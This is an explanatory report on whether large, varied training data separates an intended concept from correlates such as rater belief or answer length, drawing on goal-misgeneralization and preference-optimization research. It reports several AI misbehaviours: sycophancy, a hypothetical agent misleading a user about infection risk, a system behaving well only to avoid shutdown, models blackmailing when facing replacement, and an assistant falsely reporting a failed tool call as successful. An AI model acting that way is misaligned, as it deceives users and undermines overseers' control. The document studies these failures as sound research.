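# Whether vast, varied training data can separate the intended concept from its close correlates

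## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human judgment. People compare a model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. The developers want the model to aim at something like true answers or good outcomes, but a model that aimed at a closely related concept, such as answers people approve of, could earn nearly the same ratings. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, have long disagreed about whether a large and varied enough body of training data would separate the two concepts.

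In this report, a model "aims at" a concept if that concept predicts what the model does, both in training and in new situations. The phrase does not imply feelings or conscious purpose.

### What a model learns before anyone rates it

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how text continues, using a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task teaches the model so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like the method of long multiplication. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to track what each wants and what one of them does not know.

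The concepts that models acquire this way include "what is true" and "what this person believes". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked the cup's real colour. Copying a small part of a model's internal activity from one run into another could switch its answer from the belief to the fact. This worked in three families of models, including versions with only pretraining, though those needed a few worked examples in the prompt to report the fact reliably. A cup's colour is very different from a rater's opinion on a medical question, but models have the concepts of truth and of a person's belief before they receive any feedback.

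Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why prediction alone would produce a concept of truth: falsehoods cluster. In a set of news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false, two false ones turned up in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that registers one falsehood can therefore predict the following text better. In their simplified setting each sequence holds two statements, both true with probability ρ and both filled in at random otherwise. With many possible fillings, a model that tracks which kind of sequence it is reading lowers its prediction error on the second statement by

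H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is zero when every sequence is true and greatest when half are. "Truth" in this work means agreement with what the training text usually states, so "what most texts assert" is yet another neighbour of the concept that developers want.

### How feedback enters

After pretraining, developers train the model on judgments of its answers. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights based on the scores. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected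 answers.

Both methods use only the answer and the judgment of it, so two models that write the same answers for different reasons get the same score.

### One model and four candidates

Suppose a model answers questions and people rate the answers. The *intended concept* is what the trainers want the model to aim at, in this case true answers. A *candidate concept* is any concept that would fit the training feedback about as well as the intended one if the model aimed at it. Besides "true answers", the candidates might include "answers the rater believes", "long answers" and "confident-sounding answers". The table shows which answer each concept favours when someone asks for the capital of Australia and the rater has to choose between an answer that names Canberra and one that names Sydney.

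| Case | True answers | Answers the rater believes | Long answers | Confident-sounding answers | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater knows the capital; the Canberra answer is longer and firmer | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Rater knows the capital; the Sydney answer is longer and firmer | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
| Rater thinks it is Sydney; the answers match in length and tone | Canberra | Sydney | neither | neither | Sydney |

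If every training example resembled the top row, all four concepts would fit the data perfectly. A *distinguishing case* is an example on which two candidates call for different behaviour, as "true answers" and "long answers" do when the wrong answer is longer. The term adapts the "distinguishing levels" of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of agents that learn a proxy in place of the true goal. Its method assumes that the reward favours the true goal on such levels, but the paper concedes that in practice the reward may be wrong there. The same problem arises when the rater believes the answer is Sydney. That case distinguishes true answers from answers the rater believes, but the label favours the believed answer.

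"Long answers" and "confident-sounding answers" are *accidental candidates*, which researchers also call spurious. They match the intended concept only because of how the examples happened to be chosen. Length is a current problem for developers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a test that rewrites equivalent answers in different styles to detect reward models that prefer length or formatting for their own sake. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* that when they prepared preference data for a family of Japanese language models, they discarded every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. But length is accidental only if the correct answers merely happen to be longer. If raters mark an answer up because it is long, new ratings from the same people will show the same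 preference.

The *feedback process* is the route from an event in the world, through what a labeler sees and believes, to the label used in training. A *tied candidate* is a concept that matches the feedback wherever anyone gives it, because the feedback process runs through that concept. "Answers the rater believes" is a tied candidate for "true answers", since a rater can reward truth only by rewarding what they believe is true. For an AI that acts in the world, "outcomes people approve of" is likewise a tied candidate for "good outcomes".

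The *labeler* is the person or AI whose judgment becomes the label, and today it is often an AI. When LLM-jp-4 was trained, an open model from OpenAI scored most answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the best and worst answers to a prompt became a pair. Replacing a person with an AI judge changes whose belief the label records, but that belief is still tied with the intended concept. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, describes using an AI judge for chat and, for mathematics, a program that compares the model's result with a reference answer. The tied candidate in mathematics is "matches the reference answer", which comes much closer to truth wherever reference answers are dependable. The Olmo team used no judge for the preference pairs of its reasoning models. They took the preferred answer from a large model and the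 rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, so "answers like the larger model's" fits every pair by construction.

A *systematic error* is a labeling mistake that follows a pattern a model can learn. If raters all think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model can learn that mistake from their labels, but random noise such as occasional misclicks gives it no rule to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, as a typical result, because flawed feedback lets a model remove much of its training error by learning a simple but unwanted rule.

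### Honest reporters and evaluation simulators

Truth and the rater's belief also correspond to two ways a model might produce its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagines a model that has information its overseers cannot see. The model could be a direct translator, which turns its internal information about the situation into an answer, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the visible evidence and gives that as its answer. If the people who label the training examples never make a mistake, the two behave identically on those examples, so they have the same loss, the number that training reduces.

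Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the broader name *evaluation simulator* for a model that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct, since the evaluator need not be a person. They call the direct translator an *honest reporter*, a model that answers with its own best estimate of the truth. In their terms, an answer is truthful if it states the actual value, and honest if it states the value the model finds most probable given what it has observed. A model that mistakenly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is therefore honest when it says so. In practice, a model that aims at true answers reports honestly, and how often its reports are true depends on how much it knows.

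Their paper also gives an exact counterpart to the idea of rival candidates. Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other objective, and S the set of conditions under which training takes place. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every condition σ in S,

the set of policies that maximise the expected value of U under σ = the set of policies that maximise the expected value of Ũ under σ,

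where a policy is a rule for choosing answers. Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some condition, possibly outside S, under which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. Both can hold at once. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label in training is right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are then equally good policies, and they part ways on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. (The definition demands that the best policies coincide exactly. "Candidate concept" is looser and asks only for about as good a fit.)

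When several candidates fit the training data equally well, what the model learns depends on *inductive bias*, a training method's tendency to find some solutions before others that fit equally well.

### Two things called vast data

"Vast data" can mean pretraining text or feedback, and the quantities are very different. Liu and colleagues trained their models on about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their preference data had 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. They kept only pairs in which each sequence had at most about 64,000 tokens, so the larger set has at most roughly 20 billion tokens, under 0.2 percent of the pretraining figure. Ettinger and colleagues report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, compared with 200,000 prompts for preference training and 104,869 for reinforcement learning in their reasoning models. Prompts undercount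 the judgments, because in reinforcement learning the model writes several answers to each prompt and each is scored, but feedback is still far smaller than pretraining data.

Pretraining text teaches a model which concepts exist, while feedback influences which of them it aims at. Marks and colleagues argue that feedback training mostly selects and refines characters the model can already portray, and does not rebuild its stock of concepts. As evidence, they note that tools for breaking a network's internal activity into separate features, when fitted to a model after pretraining, usually still work on that model after feedback training. They are unsure how complete their account is, and the division has exceptions, since text that describes how an AI behaves can influence what it does without any rater involved. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases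 of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

A trillion more words of web text may sharpen a model's concepts of both truth and what raters believe, without adding any label that favours one over the other.

### The reply and the rejoinder

People who expect rich data to separate the intended concept from its correlates argue by elimination. Each new kind of example can reveal errors in a wrong candidate, and training moves the model away from candidates that make them. After enough varied examples, the remaining candidates will be the intended concept and others so close to it that the difference hardly matters. Pretraining helps because the model already has the intended concept and does not have to build it from ratings. The match also does not need to be perfect,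 since people's own values differ. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expects the gap between trained and human values to shrink with more data, and notes that models that learned human faces from examples rarely leave out the nose.

The rejoinder is that examples can rule out some candidate concepts but not all the unintended ones. An example counts against a concept only if its label conflicts with that concept, and a rater's label never conflicts with the belief that produced it. More ratings from the same process will therefore keep fitting "answers the rater believes" and "outcomes the rater approves of", however varied the questions. When the rater is wrong, the label counts against the concept "true answers". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that raters' errors are regular enough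 that the best predictor of their answers would include those errors. On this view, the difference between what people approve of and what is good matters most in a capable system, because such a system can find the cases where people approve of something bad.

In real training runs, rich data may not clear away all the accidental candidates and leave only the tied ones, though the two sides can seem to agree that it does at least that much. The data would have to contain distinguishing cases for every accidental candidate, including those nobody has thought of, and enough of them to outweigh any pull the training method has towards simple features such as length. In 2026, the developers of LLM-jp-4 filtered for length by hand instead of relying on the variety of their data. They could do this because they already knew what to look for.

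## How varied examples rule out accidental candidates

### The arithmetic of elimination

The case for rich data starts from how soon a wrong candidate slips up. Suppose a candidate concept disagrees with the labels on a share e of the cases from which trainers draw their examples, and suppose each example is an independent draw. The chance that one example fails to expose the candidate is 1 − e, so the chance that it survives n examples without contradicting a label is

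(1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.1 percent, the candidate agrees with 999 of every 1,000 labels, and a person reading the data might never notice the difference. But the chance that it matches every label across 10,000 examples is about 0.005 percent.

Trainers have to worry about many candidates at once. If there are a billion of them, and each disagrees with the labels at least 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that any survives is at most a billion times the chance for one. Keeping that below 1 percent requires

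10^9 × (1 − e)^n ≤ 0.01, which holds once n ≥ ln(10^11) / e,

or about 25,000 examples. This is the standard bound for a finite set of hypotheses, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents as part of a survey of deep learning theory. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so a thousand times as many candidates adds only about 7,000 examples. The rate of disagreement matters far more.

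| Share of cases where each candidate disagrees with the label | Examples that clear a billion candidates | Examples that clear a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.0001% | 25 million | 32 million |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

By this estimate, the 154,561 preference pairs used to train the smaller LLM-jp-4 model would rule out a billion candidates even if each candidate disagreed with only one label in 6,000.

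A neural network does not pick from a numbered list of concepts, and nobody can count the ones it could represent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version of the bound that replaces the count with a weight. Each hypothesis h gets a weight P(h) before anyone looks at the data, and the weights add up to at most one. If errors range from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis satisfies

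expected error ≤ error on the n examples + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

Wilson gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, those that a shorter program can produce, so even a network with billions of parameters can have a meaningful guarantee if it compresses well. The formula also covers hypotheses that make some errors in training. Real labels contain random mistakes, so even the intended concept will disagree with a few of them. Allowing for errors requires many more examples. For a billion equally weighted candidates, a margin of 0.1 percent and 99 percent confidence, the formula requires about 12.7 million examples, while the simpler formula needed 25,000.

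Both formulas apply only to the kind of cases the examples came from. If a candidate always matches the label on such cases, e is zero, (1 − e)^n equals 1 for every n, and no number of examples will rule it out. Only a different kind of example, on which the candidate gives the wrong label, can raise e above zero. Suppose the correct answer happens to be longer in every pair. A million such pairs would not rule out the candidate "long answers". If the trainers mix in pairs whose wrong answer is longer, so that these make up 1 percent of the data, the candidate's chance of surviving 10,000 pairs drops below one in 10^43.

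### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. They trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still played skilfully but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

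The levels differed in their layouts and dangers, and the agents' skill carried over to new ones. But the coin was in the same position in all 100,000, so moving right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with another training algorithm and about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as in the original. With the coin always at the end, the agent still learned to run to the end, and making the coin invisible hardly changed its score. With coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, it learned to fetch them, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one. The agent needed only enough variation to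 make running to the end a worse strategy than fetching the coin, not examples of every coin position.

A little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and made the region larger from one run to the next. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner is still a good first move when the cheese is near it, so the agent loses little reward by following the wrong rule.

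Varying one feature also doesn't separate other features that still occur together. In another maze, the target was a yellow line in a random place, which ruled out position as a candidate but left colour and shape together in every example. When the researchers then offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

### When distinguishing cases are rare

The 2 percent that sufficed in CoinRun does not hold generally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a more systematic test with three maze games. In the first, cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lies on the same square as a dish. In the third, the agent is rewarded for opening chests with keys. Most levels have few keys and many chests, so an agent that just collects as many keys as it can does well. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing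 levels, those that penalise the wrong goal, from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, and also trained agents with none of these levels and with only these levels. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels only.

Ordinary training, which draws levels at random in the given proportions, taught the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the total in two of the games and about 1 percent in the game with the dish. That is a much higher share than the elimination arithmetic would suggest. In the arithmetic a single contradiction is fatal, while in training it is only a small loss. The researchers prove a result that captures the difference. Scale the rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, and suppose training stops at any policy within ε of the best average score. If the share of distinguishing levels is α, and

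α ≤ ε,

then some policy that follows the wrong goal on every level still counts as good enough, since the most it can lose is α. The theorem establishes that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on the training method's inductive bias, and in the experiments it did happen.

The alternative is to train for minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. Another part of the training program, called the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary makes these rare distinguishing levels common. In theory, an agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best score on every mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing ones were at the start.

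The results depended on the adversary. The simpler version stored and replayed high-regret levels, and the stronger one also made small edits to them to create similar levels. When the researchers gave the stronger adversary exact regret values, computed by solving each maze, agents learned the intended goal at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Usually nobody can compute regret exactly, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the best score the agent had ever reached on a level. With that estimate, the stronger adversary did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because the agent seldom scored well enough by chance for the estimate to reflect how much better it could do.

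The trainers did not have to know which wrong goal the agent had learned, which is an important advantage over LLM-jp-4's length filter. The method does need some way to reach distinguishing cases, though. When the original levels included none, it worked only if the adversary's edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

### The argument from faces

In the games, the researchers built in the misleading correlation on purpose. People who expect rich data to succeed can point to what networks learn from large natural collections. The best-known argument of this kind is Grace's, about pictures of human faces. It answers a 2009 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If someone writes down human values but leaves out one part, such as boredom, the best future according to the rest might be a single perfect moment repeated forever.

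Grace replies that leaving out a whole component is the wrong error to worry about. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet a network trained on photographs does not leave out the nose the way a child drawing from memory does. Almost none of the many generated faces Grace had looked at had obviously wrong features, though one was made of neon green goo. On this view, people forget to include boredom because they write values down from memory, and learning from examples avoids that mistake. Grace adds that people seem to acquire many of their own values from examples, so an AI's errors might be no larger than the differences between people. The argument does not cover a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want.

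Nearly every photograph of a face contradicts a concept of faces without noses, so training rules out that candidate almost at once. The success of face generators is therefore evidence that training rules out candidates that often disagree with the data, but it is weaker evidence about candidates that disagree with the data once in a million examples.

Some critics objected that producing a typical face is too easy a test. They argued that an AI pursuing a goal looks for the highest-scoring outcome, so the right comparison is the image that a face-recognising network rates as most face-like, which they expect to look bizarre. Defenders of the analogy answered that the most probable output of a face generator is an ordinary face, and one of them produced such a face as a demonstration. The critics replied that the most probable essay is a poor guide to the best essay, and that an optimising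 system looks for the best. Others doubted that agents work this way, because the image that most strongly activates a person's face-detecting circuits would probably look strange too, and people do not spend their lives searching for it. The disagreement is about whether an AI would use its learned concept to recognise good options among those it meets, or would search for whatever triggers the concept most strongly.

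Ronny Fernandez raised a different problem with the comparison. He argued that people recognise faces perfectly but do not perfectly recognise worlds that are high in human values. The training data may include plans or outcomes that look wonderful to us but are awful, and a network that learns to classify them as we do will make the same mistake.

This objection is more serious for the present question because it applies however the AI uses the concept. If people agree that a picture shows a human face, they can hardly be wrong. "Looks like a face to people" and "looks like a face" are the same concept, so a network that learns the first has learned the second. An outcome, however, can look good to people without being good. Generated faces are good evidence that varied examples remove accidental candidates, but weak evidence about candidates tied to the labeler's judgment, because for faces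 that tie does no harm.

### Circumstances that never arise in training

Even if varied examples removed every accidental candidate and labelers made no errors, a wrong concept could still fit all the training data. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" fitted every example equally well. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but a system that had learned the first concept would keep booking tables. In their imagined dialogue, it even misleads her about the risk of infection to get her to go.

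The training examples could not separate the two concepts because no pandemic evenings had occurred yet. Had one occurred, Alice would have labelled it correctly, and her label would have counted against the restaurant concept. Neither the choice of examples nor her feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues call features of the training period such as the absence of a pandemic "fixed", and note that there are always many. Their other examples are that no major world war is under way, that clean water is cheap and plentiful in developed countries, and that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

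They also produced the effect in a small simulation. An agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. When these agents ran for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields, collecting fewer apples as a result, even though shields had never earned points and the reward was correct throughout. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

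Language models show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues gave a model ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the unknown values before evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before it answered. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained classifiers to flag unsafe conversations. In their training data, whenever an assistant called an outside program, the call succeeded and the label was "safe". When they tested a conversation in which the call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked, the classifier did not flag it, because it had learned to treat all such calls as safe.

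When two concepts fit the training data equally well, trainers can often separate them by inventing the missing case. They could write dialogues set in a pandemic, or include program calls that fail. But as Shah and colleagues say, it is difficult to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before the system is in use. People miss some even in narrow tasks. One skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays predicted it more often for hospitals whose patients were in worse health. If specialists can overlook a ruler in a photograph, trainers are unlikely to list every fact about the present world that might change.

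Every training example takes place in training, and this feature is especially hard to vary. Shah and colleagues compare a system that does its task as intended with one that pursues some other goal but behaves well because its developers may shut it down otherwise. The two act identically throughout training, even if the feedback is perfect. Developers can disguise a test as real use, but that helps only while the system cannot tell the difference.

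### How much variety language models need

Controlled experiments with small models suggest that training data needs a certain amount of variety and that longer training cannot replace it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied how many sentence templates surrounded the same facts in a model's pretraining text. With very few templates, the models mostly failed to recall the facts in new contexts however long they trained, and long training could even push their predictions further from the correct distribution. With many templates, the models needed more training before they learned the facts, because a model needs enough examples to find what the contexts have in common.

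*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a sharper threshold. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, had to infer a task from examples in their input. Each task was defined by a hidden direction in space, and the training tasks covered only some of the directions. The models handled the remaining directions only once the training region extended about 120 degrees from its centre, where 90 degrees would cover half the sphere and 180 all of it. The threshold was almost the same for networks with two, three and ten layers, so adding layers did not compensate for narrow data.

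The most detailed evidence on models in commercial use comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they worked on their own and faced replacement. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tool use. In the terms used above, "the assistant is only chatting" was a fixed feature of the data.

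To close the gap, the researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the test, in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Misbehaviour, averaged over scenarios of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and training on roughly 85 million tokens of them reduced it to about 1 percent. A very different dataset of 3 million tokens also reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but doesn't have to act. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

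Variety was only part of the cause, because the quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its published principles, the rate rose to 19 percent. Another experiment isolates variety better. The researchers kept the users' requests from existing chat exercises, but added descriptions of tools the model did not need and made the accompanying instructions more varied. Misbehaviour in the test scenarios then fell faster during training. The effect was small but significant. As with the coins near the end of the level, a modest change to a fixed feature improved behaviour in situations unlike any in the data.

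Gaps in the data can still cause problems. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 85,000 labelled conversations, but the classifiers often missed kinds of failure that the data had left out. Adding detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data raised the average share of these failures caught from 39 percent to only 45 percent. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot list and train on every situation in which a model might misbehave.

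Another approach keeps the examples the same and changes what the model is trained on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on the same chats, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things and a general liking for American things equally well. Before the chats, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. Because of this difference in documents, the first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

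The same method reduced the number of examples needed in a more realistic test, in which a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. Li and colleagues varied the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With 41 million tokens of explanatory documents, one model needed only about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. On another model, the advantage disappeared at the largest amounts of data when the conversations included the assistant's written reasoning. The documents explained in advance what the examples were meant to teach, so trainers can use this method only if they can put the intended concept into words.

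## Why more data of the same kind leaves a correlated feature in place

### From candidates to weights

Training adjusts numerical weights, so a model can end up scoring answers mostly by their quality and partly by their length. The elimination arithmetic does not cover this case because it treats a candidate concept as either still possible or ruled out. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weight a correlated feature keeps with unlimited examples.

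One analysis of direct preference optimization uses a simplified model in which each response has a list of features φ and a score θ·φ, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Causal features determine how good a response is, and spurious features, such as length, do not. The analysis assumes that changing only a response's spurious features would not change labelers' preferences. Under this assumption, a spurious feature is an accidental candidate, and the labels contain no systematic error.

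For each pair, let Δφ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

−log σ(β θ̃·Δφ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ̃ is the change in the weights since preference training began, and β is a setting that limits this change, with larger values keeping the model closer to its starting point. The margin β θ̃·Δφ measures how strongly the change favours the preferred response. The loss falls as the margin grows.

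Each training step moves the weights along the average of (1 − σ(margin)) Δφ. At the start, every margin is zero and 1 − σ is one half, so the first step is in the direction of μ, the average of Δφ. If preferred responses are longer on average, that step already increases the weight on length.

The push weakens as the margins grow. For small margins, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, with an error below 0.02 as long as z stays between −1 and 1. With this approximation the average push is

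(β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σθ̃,

where Σ is the second-moment matrix, a table of the average products of the feature differences. Training comes to rest when the push is zero, which happens when

Σθ̃ = (2/β) μ.

The number of examples does not appear in this equation. More pairs from the same source give better estimates of μ and Σ, but they do not change the solution.

### Mean bias and leakage

Suppose there is one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Choose units in which the average squared difference between two responses is 1 for both features, and set β to 1. Let r be the average product of the two differences, which is positive if the better response in a pair tends to be the longer one. Let μ_q and μ_l be the average leads of the preferred response in quality and in length. The equation then gives

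quality weight = 2(μ_q − r μ_l) / (1 − r²)

length weight = 2(μ_l − r μ_q) / (1 − r²).

The table keeps the average lead in quality at 0.2 and varies the rest.

| Situation | r | Average lead in length | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length has no connection with quality or with winning | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mean bias only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leakage only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
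| Mean bias and leakage | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Mean bias and leakage in exact balance | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

Mean bias gives length weight directly, because preferred responses are longer on average and length therefore helps predict the winner. Leakage comes from the correlation between length and quality. Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight intended for causal features that leaks into spurious ones, but in this example the leaked weight is negative. Since preferred responses are better and better responses tend to be longer, one would expect preferred responses to be longer. In the third row they are not, so the best fit counts length against a response.

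Under the main theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if there is mean bias or causal–spurious correlation. The appendix defines "generically" to mean that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane, which a randomly chosen point almost never falls on. The last row of the table is an exception because the two terms cancel exactly.

### When the two terms cancel

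This balance can arise without coincidence because the labels connect μ to Σ. Suppose labelers respond to quality alone and follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of noisy comparisons. They then prefer response A to response B with probability σ(k × A's lead in quality), for some constant k. When these leads are small, the preferred response's average lead in any feature is k/2 times the average product of that feature's difference and the quality difference. This gives μ_q = k/2 and μ_l = (k/2)r, so μ_l = r μ_q and the length weight is zero. With k = 0.4 and r = 0.5, this gives the last row of the table.

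With more features, the condition for zero spurious weight is that preferred responses lead in the spurious features by exactly as much as their lead in the causal features would predict:

μ_s = Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c,

where the subscripts c and s mark the causal and spurious parts of μ and Σ. Bradley–Terry labels that depend only on the causal features meet this condition when margins are small. Large margins do not bring the spurious weight back either, because with unlimited data the exact loss has its minimum at the labelers' own weights, and their weight on length is zero. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the terms cancel for any labels that depend on the causal features alone. The theorem therefore needs a qualification. Correlation with quality does not by itself give length a lasting weight, even though the first training step moves towards it. (A starting model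 that already favoured long answers would keep that preference, since θ̃ measures only the change.)

In the appendix proof, Moya and colleagues mention exact cancellation but dismiss it as negligible, without noting that this ordinary kind of label produces it. Their appendix also includes a simulation with such labels and correlated features. The spurious weight first rose, then drifted down, and after 15,000 steps was still above the formula's prediction. They attribute the gap to margins too large for the approximation. The exact loss has its minimum at zero spurious weight, so the remaining weight must come from the finite sample of 10,000 pairs or from unfinished training.

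Another simulation is harder to reconcile with the argument. Its settings also list labels that depend only on causal features, yet accuracy stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 training pairs when the spurious features changed sign. That change would not affect a model that gave the spurious features no weight. Elsewhere, the same appendix describes labels that depend on both kinds of feature, which could explain the result.

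Spurious weight on length persists if labelers respond to length itself, because the model then learns their taste. It can also persist when labelers respond only to quality, if the model's features measure quality imperfectly. For example, if a model has two features, a causal one and length, and each equals the true difference in quality plus independent noise of equal variance, the best fit gives them equal weight. If the noise in length had only a tenth of the variance, length would get ten times the weight of the causal feature. More pairs from the same source would not remove this weight, because length carries real information about which response is better.

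*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses data of this kind. Its labels depend on a hidden quality that the causal features measure with noise, and the spurious features track the same quality. A model trained on these pairs chose correctly 86.0 percent of the time on data like its training data, but only 71.0 percent of the time when the spurious features carried no information. Language models probably resemble this case more than the ideal one, because a model is unlikely to have an exact internal measure of how good an answer is.

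### What more pairs can and cannot fix

A trained model's shortfall in use has two parts. Estimation error comes from training on a finite number of pairs, n, and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training conditions and the best weights for the conditions of use, and it does not depend on n.

Spurious weight does harm only if the spurious feature behaves differently after training. To a first approximation, the model's objective changes by

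(β/2) θ̃_s·(μ_s in use − μ_s in training).

In the fourth row of the table, where length has a weight of 0.13, the average margin in training is 0.087. If the better responses in deployment were shorter by 0.15 on average, instead of longer by 0.15 as in training, the margin would fall to 0.047. If length had the same relation to quality as in training, the margin would not change.

Moya and colleagues tested the effect of data volume with a small neural network. They gave each response a hidden quality score and generated labels from it. They then passed ten causal features, ten spurious features and one extra shortcut through a fixed random network, so that individual features were not identifiable in the trained model's input. In the test, the spurious features pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was about 25 percent with both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs, compared with 50 percent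 for guessing.

The experiment's settings strongly favored the shortcut, which tracked quality almost exactly, while the noise in each causal feature was as large as the variation in quality. Relying on the shortcut was therefore the best way to predict the labels. The experiment confirms that more data of the same kind does not help in such a case, but it cannot show how often real preference data contain a shortcut more informative than the causal features.

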